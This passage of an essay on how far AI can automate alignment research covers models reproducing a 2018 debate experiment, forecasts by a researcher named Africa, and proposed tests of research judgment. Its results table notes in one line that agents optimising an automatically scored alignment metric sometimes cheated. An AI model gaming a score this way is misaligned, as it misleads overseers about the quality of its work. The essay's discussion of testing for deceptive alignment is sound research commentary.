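These failures may end sooner than expected. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on LessWrong, describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate as a way of supervising AI. In the experiment, two debaters take turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, a small neural network, sees only six pixels before it decides. The models had to write code that trained the judge and ran the debate.

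The author listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and graded three attempts by each model. Before GPT-5, almost no attempt met all 14, while all three of GPT-5.6's attempts did. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, though the ability seems to appear suddenly if only complete successes are counted. Models like o3 wrote nearly correct programs with subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent.

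A simple calculation shows why the change looks so abrupt. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability. If that probability is 80%, it meets all of them only 4% of the time. This rises to 23% of the time at 90%, and 49% at 95%. Someone who saw only the final programs might conclude that models had not improved for years and then improved suddenly.

The same thing could be happening with open-ended research. A rejected paper doesn't show whether the next model's paper will be almost good enough. Better attempts might also make a task easier to train on. No check could tell attempts at the debate experiment apart when all of them were hopeless, but once some were partly right, the list of requirements could separate better ones from worse ones, as reinforcement learning requires. A task can therefore look impossible to verify partly because models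 are still bad at it.

This is a good reason to doubt that present weaknesses will last, but reproducing an experiment isn't the same as doing new research. Somebody had already decided in 2018 that debate was worth studying and found a way to test it with digits. The models may have learned about the paper in training, and the author could write the 14 requirements because the right answer was known. Nobody has such a list in advance for new research, and meeting 12 of 14 requirements for a good experiment doesn't help much if the agent is studying the wrong question.

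### Turning worries into questions

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the hardest part of alignment research to automate comes before the experiments, when researchers have to turn a vague concern into a precise question and decide whether the question captures what worried them. For example, they need a definition of deceptive alignment that is exact enough to test, and some reason to believe that a model which passes the test isn't deceptive. He says three of five research agendas he considered lacked the right crisp questions.

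In March 2026, Africa expected AI to almost completely automate running clearly specified experiments for most alignment tasks within six to 12 months. He thought mathematical theory might take six to 12 months longer. He expected AI to be a useful partner in turning concerns into questions, perhaps doubling people's productivity, with no sudden change within 18 months. He suspected that deciding which research directions matter would be the last thing AI takes over.

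In the earlier example, where 30% of alignment work stays at human speed, even doubling the speed of that part would raise the overall speed-up from about 2.7 times to about 4.5 times.

The August study fits Africa's view fairly well. Agents could reduce deception because people had already turned a worry about dishonest AI into several benchmarks. The results on open-ended research fit it too, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because he was one of the experts who graded the persona paper. He admits that there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI can formulate questions.

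He also describes what would change his mind. If researchers had tools that quickly derived testable predictions from a proposed definition, they could reject bad definitions by experiment, and more of the work would become empirical, much as Carlsmith hopes. Taste might also turn out to be mostly reasoning and searching through possibilities, in which case models could improve at it suddenly.

### The missing experiment

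The results so far differ mainly by how people judged the work:

| Kind of research | Who or what judged it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measurable alignment score | Automatic scoring | Agents did much better than the human baselines, but they sometimes cheated and one method failed at full scale |
| Reproducing a known experiment | A list of 14 requirements | All three attempts by the newest model succeeded |
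| Small, well-specified safety projects | The researcher running them | Agents completed up to a few weeks of human work, with poor choices along the way |
| Open-ended research questions | The original authors | Both papers were clear rejections |
| Turning a vague concern into a testable question | No experiment described here | Africa expects modest help from AI |
| Making an overall safety assessment | No experiment described here | Unknown |

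Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on studies completed after its training data ends. The most useful missing experiment would do this with many alignment studies. The agents would be given only what was known when each study began, then choose between several possible experiments, predict the results and say what conclusions they would draw. Experienced researchers who hadn't seen the studies would do the same. This would measure judgment separately from engineering, which agents already do well.

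Kirgis and colleagues came closest to this, but two studies are far too few to measure judgment precisely. An agent that was only as good as a human researcher would win two out of two comparisons a quarter of the time. It would win at least 60 out of 100 independent comparisons only about 3% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. Predictions also take much less work to score than whole papers, so 100 comparisons should be feasible.

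Researchers have begun testing AI's research judgment. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research agents' early judgments, cites an August 2026 post by Baig, Joren and Benton on whether AI can judge proposals for safety research. It also cites TasteVal, a test that compares AI systems' experimental taste with that of human experts. Such tests may soon show how quickly AI's judgment is improving in alignment research specifically.

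Published studies are an imperfect standard for scoring agents, because alignment researchers may share mistakes that nobody has found, and an agent that made the same mistakes would score well. Researchers could reduce this problem by including studies whose conclusions later turned out to be wrong and checking whether the agents doubted them. They could also include failed projects. People rarely publish these, but automated researchers may help because they record their failures by default.
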